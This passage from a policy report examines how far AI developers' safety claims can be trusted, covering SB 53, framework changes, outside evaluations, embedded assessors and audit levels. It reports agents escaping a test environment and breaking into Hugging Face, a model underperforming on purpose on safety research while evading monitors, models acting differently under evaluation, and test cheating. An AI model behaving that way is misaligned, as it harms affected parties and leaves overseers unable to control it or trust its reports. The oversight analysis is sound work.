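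| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

A company with a weak framework can hardly argue that nobody in the industry could make a stronger commitment if a competitor has already made it. Adopting every best practice at once may still be harder for a small developer, since each company chose the commitments that suited it. Even a framework that combined all these practices would earn only 54% of the available marks. It would fall furthest short in risk analysis, where companies may need methods that researchers are still developing.

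The largest gap is in governance, and closing it needs no scientific breakthrough. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most also had almost nothing on how they would look for dangers not yet identified.

These low scores partly reflect the choice of criteria, which follow an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors. A critic could reasonably doubt that rules for nuclear plants suit software. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring requires judgement and that a low score may be natural in such a young field. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so others can dispute each one. They scored only what companies had written, so a company may be more or less careful in practice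 than its framework suggests.

OpenAI scored 83% in the study by Wang and colleagues, while the best framework scored only 34% in SaferAI's, because the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had done what they pledged, including easy things such as publishing a model's limitations. SaferAI compared the companies' plans with those of industries that have managed serious hazards for decades.

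### Why nobody can show that a vague promise is broken

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies described important steps, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". These phrases leave room for judgement about a technology that changes quickly, but they also make it almost impossible to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

A safety commitment is easier to check when it is specific. Suppose one company promises not to release any model that solves more than half the problems on a named hacking test until outside experts have tried and failed to defeat its safeguards. Anyone who learns the score, the release date and the experts' findings can tell whether the company kept its promise. Suppose a second company promises to consider appropriate safeguards for models that pose a severe risk, then releases a skilled hacking model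 without new ones. It can reply that the risk was not severe, or that it considered safeguards and found none appropriate. Even a regulator with access to all the company's emails might be unable to prove a breach.

A declaration that the second company complied with its framework is therefore probably true, but it is worthless as evidence of safety because a reckless company could truthfully declare the same thing.

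SB 53 may even reward vagueness, because it fines companies for breaking their own frameworks. A company that says it "will" run an outside test risks a penalty of up to $1 million if it skips the test once, while a company that says it "may" run one can skip every test at no legal risk. A lawyer protecting the first company would advise it to change "will" to "may". The ban on misleading statements limits this problem somewhat, and New York's demand for detail may limit it more. The EU can also object that a framework does not meet the code's criteria, whether or not the company follows the framework.

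An early dispute under SB 53 was about what OpenAI's safety framework required. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability. The group argued that the framework required safeguards in case the model acted against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested this model could not do. It said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

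Both readings concern a sentence that OpenAI wrote and could have written more clearly. The company also interpreted the rule and ran the test that determined whether the rule applied.

### Late system cards

Publication dates are easier to check than promises about risk, and several companies released models in 2025 before they had published the safety documents people expected:

- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card, its name for a system card, about three weeks later. Google called the initial release experimental. Sixty British politicians accused it that August of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.
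- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. It said the model was not at the frontier and did not need one.
- xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety framework. It released Grok 4 in July and published a model card and the framework in August.

A company that publishes a system card late may have finished its tests and been slow to write them up. But in the first weeks after release, when an unknown fault is most likely to surprise people, users have no evidence that the company ran the tests. The list also can't show how often companies are late, since critics have more reason to record missing cards than punctual ones.

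SB 53 now requires developers to publish the main facts about a model no later than they release it, so publishing late, which was an embarrassment in 2025, could now lead to a fine. But the duty covers only frontier models, and OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 suggests how disputes might arise. Whether a model counts as a frontier model depends on how much computing power was used to train it, which outsiders usually cannot measure. The law does require California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, and to consider whether outsiders can verify which models the definitions cover.

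### Frameworks that change before they apply

Companies can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall across the industry if several companies measure risk relative to one another. Each could then cite the others as its reason for relaxing its requirements.

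In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard about a week before applying it for the first time. The revised standard no longer required protection against some of the insiders best placed to steal a model's weights. Anthropic published the change, so readers could compare the versions.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to unilaterally stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. It argued that if one careful company paused, less careful ones would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. It also committed to publishing regular risk reports. Its argument may be correct, but Anthropic could have foreseen competition when it made the promise. The promise was valuable because it committed the company to stop even when stopping would put it at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew it as that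 disadvantage became more real.

Such changes make it harder to measure how often companies keep their promises. Suppose a company promises in January to meet ten security requirements before it releases a powerful model. In May it finds it can meet only eight, deletes the other two, and releases the model in June. It has complied fully with its framework, but its security is the same as if it had broken two promises. A fair record would count the promises in force when the company began training the model as well as those in force at release.

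A company can have good reasons to change its framework, such as learning that a test does not measure anything dangerous or that a different safeguard works better. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific, and noted that outsiders cannot easily distinguish these from sensible adaptation unless companies explain the changes. SB 53 now requires companies to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. It does not require advance notice, so a company can still change a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change a few weeks later.

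### The lawsuits of November 2026

The most serious accusation of a false safety assurance concerns an incident in July 2026. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's claim that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents were apparently trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and that they accessed five customer datasets.

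California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but did not follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later.

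If this is true, OpenAI's assurances about monitoring were false, and readers could not have discovered that from its published documents. Hugging Face noticed because it was the victim. Outsiders also exposed the problem with the PIP implants, after surgeons saw them rupture.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The two totals may not count the same kinds of event, and some of the 80 may have been trivial. The Attorney General says the company refused to provide the details needed to settle either question.

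OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the Attorney General's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Those steps came after the Hugging Face hack, so they do not address the allegation that earlier assurances were misleading. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

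The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is only $2,500 per violation, so it would take 400 violations to reach the $1 million maximum for one violation of SB 53. But under the older laws, the state can also ask the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the alleged violations, whereas SB 53 provides only for a fine.

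Four nonprofit groups have also sued. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. It lists other incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups could not seek penalties under SB 53 because only the Attorney General can. These allegations are also unproven, and the incidents bear on self-certification only where they contradict assurances a company had given.

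SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report most of the 80 incidents. Under the law, a loss of control is itself a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An escape that hurts nobody is reportable only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke this, and in doing so showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to the California Legislature analysis, amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that caused actual harm. From January 2027, California must publish yearly anonymised figures on the incidents it has reviewed, but these will omit any escape that a company did not have to report and chose not to.

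## What outside evaluators find when they check developers' safety claims

Hugging Face learned what OpenAI's agents were doing because the agents had broken into its systems. A few outsiders now learn what happens inside AI companies by invitation. Two of the most detailed checks come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models. It published both on 5 November 2026, and both concern Anthropic.

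### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because if a company's models improve twice as fast, the company has half as long to understand each level of capability before the models reach the next.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on 29 October, with a team equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding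 Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

The estimate starts from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said this lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR settled on roughly double for clearly specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

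It also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, this would mean that without AI, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times the old rate. Lorica reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. They were much less sure how much of it to credit to AI.

Outsiders could hardly have worked this out from published data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that one of Anthropic's system cards had implied a speed-up of about 1.7 times, and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, when Mythos was released, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this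 year.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid speeding up other AI developers with confidential information. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can follow the argument from the index, but they have to take METR's word for much of the rest, including its reasons for thinking AI caused the acceleration. METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw it might disagree with METR.

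Redactions sometimes matter less than this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

### Anthropic's August risk report

In August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and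 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold at two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches it when both of these are true:

- The company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
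- The automation of research by AI is a plausible cause.

If the estimate of 1.97 had a margin of error of 0.6 either way, the chance that the true figure exceeded two would be about 46%. Anthropic suspected the estimate was too high, which would lower that chance, but even a 30% chance that a company has crossed its own safety threshold is worth telling people about. The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but it didn't show how close the call was.

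METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted Anthropic's main conclusion, that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the report had understated the acceleration, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Because the threshold covers expected progress, Anthropic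 could concede this without accepting METR's measurement. The amendment came five days after METR's reports, but they may not have prompted it.

"Twice as fast" can also mean several things, as a rough calculation by Cotra shows. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and experiments, and the experiments also use computing power. If work and experiments matter equally and only the work speeds up, the required speedup is squared, so the work has to go four to nine times as fast. A company could then truthfully describe the same change as AI doubling its rate of progress or as AI making its researchers up to nine times as fast. An evaluator has to establish which quantity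 the company means before checking the number.

### Reviews that supported the developer

METR has checked several other safety claims, sometimes with results that favored the developer. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it gave the company an "assurance checklist" about how the results might be misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers increased its confidence in the measurements. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, although it caught the model cheating many times. OpenAI supplied the checklist answers, so this confirmation rests partly on self-certification.

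Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage that could contribute to a later catastrophe, and it shared unredacted drafts of its report with METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed about the level of risk but doubted some of the evidence and reasoning. METR also warned that its review methods would not have held up against a developer that tried to game them.

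METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February 2026 and a revision it received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* describes the evidence in the later version as "generally clearly represented", but says that some parts could use more analysis.

The least favourable verdict came in May, when METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied on a survey of employees, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also relied heavily on evidence that the public could not see. METR said in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not considered whether Anthropic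 was right to leave this evidence out. The section's conclusion could still be correct, and METR agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

Some checks are less thorough. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed the model's ability to do AI research. METR relied mainly on scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview, all provided by Anthropic. It ran only a few tests of its own, over ten working days. Anthropic could then edit METR's draft summary, and METR signed off on the final text. An outside evaluator's name in a system card therefore doesn't mean that the evaluator measured the results beside it.

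These reviews are too few and too unrepresentative to show how often developers' safety claims are true. Most come from one nonprofit and concern one company, which volunteered for review, and companies with more to hide have less reason to do so.

### Test scores from two sources

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) analysed about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs.

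That party was usually an outside tester, so the 98.2% figure does not measure how much the public depends on developers. Developers were the only source for just 0.8% of the pairs on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on benchmarks for AI agents and 12.5% on general benchmarks. When only one party reports a result, however, nobody can compare the developer's score with an independent one.

Both the developer and an outsider had reported scores for 180 pairs. The researchers looked for the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length and the "temperature", which controls how much the answers vary at random. Outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these settings and developers 0.0%. The database may have missed settings that companies described elsewhere, and the outsiders' record is also poor. But a developer's score without settings is hard to check, which makes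 it much less credible than a kettle test with a published method.

Reuel and colleagues also found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported results on the same metric for the same model. In 94 of them (51.9%), the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Among all the roughly 900 pairs with more than one source, the share with diverging scores was 7.2%, so 51.9% is not the chance that any two published scores will disagree.

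A developer and an outside evaluator can report different scores without either being wrong. A developer might report 80% after letting its model use a calculator and think for an hour, while an outsider reports 70% after allowing neither. The second score is more relevant to a customer who plans to use the model without a calculator. The outsider may also have made a mistake, such as testing an older version of the model or using a marking program that rejects correct answers in an unexpected format.

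Chance can also produce a gap, and the 5% threshold doesn't account for it. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two runs of the test with the same settings will differ by more than five points about 44% of the time. In practice, gaps from chance are usually smaller, because models answer many questions the same way every time. To find the cause of a gap, someone would have to compare the settings or rerun the test with the same ones, but developers had not published them.

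### When developers are wrong about their own models

A developer may report everything it knows and still mislead people because it does not know enough. METR gave little weight to Anthropic's employee survey partly because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

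Companies can also misunderstand their safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an online commentary on the document of that name, highlights an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. The company had missed the gap earlier and revised its assessment of some chemical and biological risks after finding it. If it gave any assurances in those months that assumed the classifiers were working, they would have been honest errors.

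AI models are harder to test than most products because they may behave differently when they detect a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behaviour. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its cars to detect the emissions test, but an AI model may do something similar without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about it.

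In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this. If OpenAI had earlier declared that its monitors would catch such behaviour, it would have been sincere but wrong. OpenAI's own staff noticed the problem, so developers can sometimes correct these errors themselves, but people outside the company had no way to learn of this one until OpenAI published it.

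### On what terms evaluators get in

After the Hugging Face attack, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access like that of employees. Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

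On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four assessors, each with a defined task:

| Evaluator and company | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess the risks from Anthropic's models | Similar to an employee's | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
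| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge the quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests and transcripts | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally; OpenAI can request other redactions |
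| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study the internal workings of models in training | Researchers embedded at the company | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

The terms give OpenAI considerable control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It accepts no payment and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its full, unredacted findings, including material the public cannot see, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above management.

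Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This unusual restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee's warning is most useful when management would rather not confirm it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

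NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted critics who said OpenAI had not delivered what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and the work they will do, but agreed that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

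Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit. But if assessors find that an earlier assurance was wrong, customers will keep relying on it until the finding is published.

### What an embedded evaluator can establish

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by developers. One of the claims Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models have not tried to subvert their developer's controls during internal use. A single clear attempt would disprove this claim. Finding none would be less conclusive, and how strongly it supported the claim would depend on how likely Apollo was to find an attempt if there had been one.

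Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's models have a hidden problem. If an evaluator with narrow access would find it 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 15%. If an evaluator with broad access would find it 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2%. The two evaluators' reports might contain the same reassuring sentence, so readers need the lists of refused requests and redactions to judge which kind of report they have.

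What evaluators can check also depends on when they get access. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only a model's final version, shortly before release, could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who sees training and internal use can check the developer's assurances about those stages, which a buyer could not test from the finished product.

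The companies still choose who checks them, as polluting plants did in Gujarat before the experiment there. METR and Transluce take no fee for this work, so they do not lose income by being strict, but they need the company's permission to evaluate it again. Some evidence so far suggests that evaluators do not lose access for criticising a company. In May, METR published its unfavourable review of Anthropic's February report, and by October Anthropic had given it more access than before.

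Even a thorough review goes out of date. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covered. If Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast as they used to, they improved as much in that time as they previously would have in seven months.

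## Whether the product evidence applies to AI, and what checks could be added

METR's reviews cover only a few claims, mostly by one company, so we have to rely partly on evidence about kettles, factories and cars to judge how far to trust AI developers. That evidence is useful only where AI developers work under similar conditions.

### Six conditions compared

The table below compares consumer products with AI systems on the main conditions for trusting a declaration, and on whether anyone can reverse the harm from a false one.

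| Condition | Consumer products | High-risk AI systems | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Usually, with numerical limits and published test methods | Few so far; the first harmonised standard covers only quality management | The developer writes most of its own |
| Cheap detection | Yes, by testing a sample in a laboratory | Often not, because bias shows only across many people's results | No; it takes experts, computing power and access to the company |
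| Frequent checks | No; EU authorities check about 100 products per million inhabitants a year | None yet, because the rules have not started | A few detailed reviews, mostly by invitation |
| Penalty larger than the saving | Rarely for small online sellers | Possibly, with fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover | Possibly in the EU, rarely in California |
| A maker the authorities can find and sue | Established brands, but often not online sellers | Usually | Yes, for the leading American developers |
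| Harm that someone can reverse | Often, through a recall or repair | Partly; an employer can reconsider an applicant, but the job may be gone | Sometimes; a developer can switch off a model it hosts, but cannot undo an attack |

The highest failure rates in European product tests came from little-known sellers on online marketplaces, which are very different from frontier AI developers. The strictest duties in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would apply to developers with gross revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over 36 months, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the number of such companies at roughly five. These companies cannot change their names after failing a test, and customers, rivals and journalists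 begin trying each new model on the day of its release. They probably misstate simple facts, such as a test score, much less often than the marketplace sellers do.

But with so few developers, each false statement matters more. Suppose five developers each give ten important safety assurances a year, and each assurance has a 99% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the fifty is false. Having 99% of declarations true would be a great success in the kettle market, but a single false assurance about a dangerous model could contribute to a disaster.

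AI standards are also less settled. The FRONTIER Act would have assessors judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two careful experts could read the same test results and disagree because one expects larger benefits. Kettle tests involve no such judgement, so their results cannot predict how often developers will get that judgement wrong.

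A recall may also come too late for an AI model. Suppose a fault injures one kettle owner in 10,000, and the authorities order a full recall after the third injury, when about 30,000 kettles are in use. If the manufacturer had planned to sell a million, the recall prevents about 97 of the 100 injuries that the fault would have caused. But if an AI model helps someone release a dangerous pathogen, most of the harm may come from the first incident.

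The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or stop them, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). This requirement should work for a model on the developer's own computers. It would do little about a model whose weights the developer has published, since anyone may be running a copy, or about dangerous instructions that a user has already saved.

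High-risk AI systems are the closest to ordinary products, because they will use the same CE procedure and have many providers, some of them small. Their buyers are mostly organisations that can demand test results before signing a contract, which few people buying a kettle can do. But these buyers may not care about the same faults as the people the systems affect. A bank wants a credit-scoring system to predict who will default, and may not mind much if it also turns down some reliable borrowers. The product evidence gives good reason to expect missing documents and careless declarations from small providers, but it is not enough to estimate how many.

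The findings about checking apply more widely than the failure rates do. Danish taxpayers and Gujarati auditors reported more accurately when someone independent could find out the truth, and that effect doesn't depend on the technology. But no study has tested whether independent checking also improves accuracy for claims that nobody can yet measure reliably.

### How frontier laws compare with enforced self-regulation

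Frontier laws include some elements of Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, in which a company writes its own rules and a regulator approves them:

| Element | SB 53 (California) | EU AI Act and code of practice | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company writes its own rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The state sets minimum content | Topics only | Yes, through the code's criteria if the company signs | Yes, in rules that a Commerce Department official would write |
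| A regulator approves the rules before they apply | No | No, though the AI Office can object to them | No |
| An independent group checks compliance | Not required | The code asks for internal oversight, which need not be independent of the company | An outside auditor, every year |
| Someone must tell the state about an ignored danger | No, but the law protects staff who choose to | No | An outside assessor must report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours |
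| Breaches carry a penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of turnover or 15 million euros | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

None of the three requires a regulator to approve the rules first. Prior approval could have prevented the dispute between OpenAI and the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex, because an official reviewing OpenAI's framework could have asked what the disputed sentence meant and had it rewritten.

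However, an official who doesn't understand a framework may approve a weak one, and the company can then point to that approval when something goes wrong. Approval could also become a formality, as it seems to have done for mine operators who filled in the agency's own questionnaire. Approval would be most useful for checking that each commitment is specific enough that someone could later tell whether the company broke it. This takes less expertise than judging whether the commitments will prevent a catastrophe.

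A voluntary agreement covers part of what the laws leave out. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety and to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. By then, each also aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

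An internal team and a board committee seem very similar to Braithwaite's compliance group. Whether they work the same way will depend on who controls the team's pay and promotions, and on whether the team has to tell anyone outside the company when management overrules it. The pledges are not legally binding, and the auditors have no deadline.

### Attestation, penalties and random checks

The simplest design is a bare attestation, a signed statement with no checks and no particular penalty. It costs almost nothing, identifies someone as responsible and gives investigators a record to compare with the facts after an accident. But a company that expects no investigation has little reason to be careful about what it signs. ARI quotes California's expert report on frontier AI policy, which concluded that transparency is not enough without independent verification. The report's reason was that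 companies can mislead the public even when the evidence is available, as tobacco companies did.

Random checks and fines give the signatory a reason to be careful. There are few frontier developers, but each makes many claims, so an inspector can sample claims instead of companies. Suppose a developer makes 100 checkable safety claims a year and five are false. An inspector who fully checks ten of the 100, chosen at random, has a 42% chance of finding at least one false claim. Checking thirty raises the chance to 84%.

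The fines would have to be large. If an inspector checks one claim in ten, and a developer saves $50 million with a single false claim, the fine must exceed $500 million to cancel the expected gain. That is far above California's maximum for one violation. At the FRONTIER Act's $1 million a day, a violation would have to last about sixteen months to reach that amount. Of the existing penalties, only the EU's could be high enough, and only for a developer with annual revenue above roughly $17 billion. Developers also risk losing customers, which would reduce the fine needed and may worry them more than the fine.

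Whistleblowers can reveal what an inspector would struggle to find, such as whether managers knew a claim was false. Protection from dismissal helps, but it may not make up for a damaged career or lost company shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial wrongdoing up to 30% of the money it collects. At that rate, a $1 million fine would earn the whistleblower $300,000, less than many AI researchers make in a year.

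None of this does much about honest error, because an employee who sincerely believes that a safeguard works has nothing to report.

### Third-party audits and the four assurance levels

An outside auditor may have methods the developer lacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that auditors use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and to judge their practices against relevant standards. It also proposes that auditors examine the whole company, because a model that never goes on sale can still cause harm. OpenAI's agents caused such harm when they broke into Hugging Face.

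Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
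| AAL-3 | A wider range of systems, processes and risks, taking fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

At the start of 2026, nobody could yet carry out an AAL-4 audit, the only level that would rule out serious deception. PIP deceived its notified body for years by controlling what the inspectors saw, and a dishonest developer could deceive an AAL-1 auditor the same way. METR's recent work at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews and access to internal data, but METR could not explore the company's systems freely.

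Grading also makes audit reports easier to compare. A finding of no serious problem is weak reassurance if the auditor spent a week reading documents the company had selected, but much stronger reassurance if the auditor had months of access to training records and staff.

AI systems change so often that an audit can become misleading within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the assumptions behind it and to lapse when any of them stops being true. For example, an auditor might conclude that a model is safe to sell because a filter screens every conversation for dangerous requests. If the company later exempts some customers from the filter, the conclusion should lapse immediately rather than at the next annual audit.

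Some of the proposal's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that assess AI systems or products. They know the work well, but their employers could gain influence or income if governments required audits.

### Auditors whom the developer does not choose or pay

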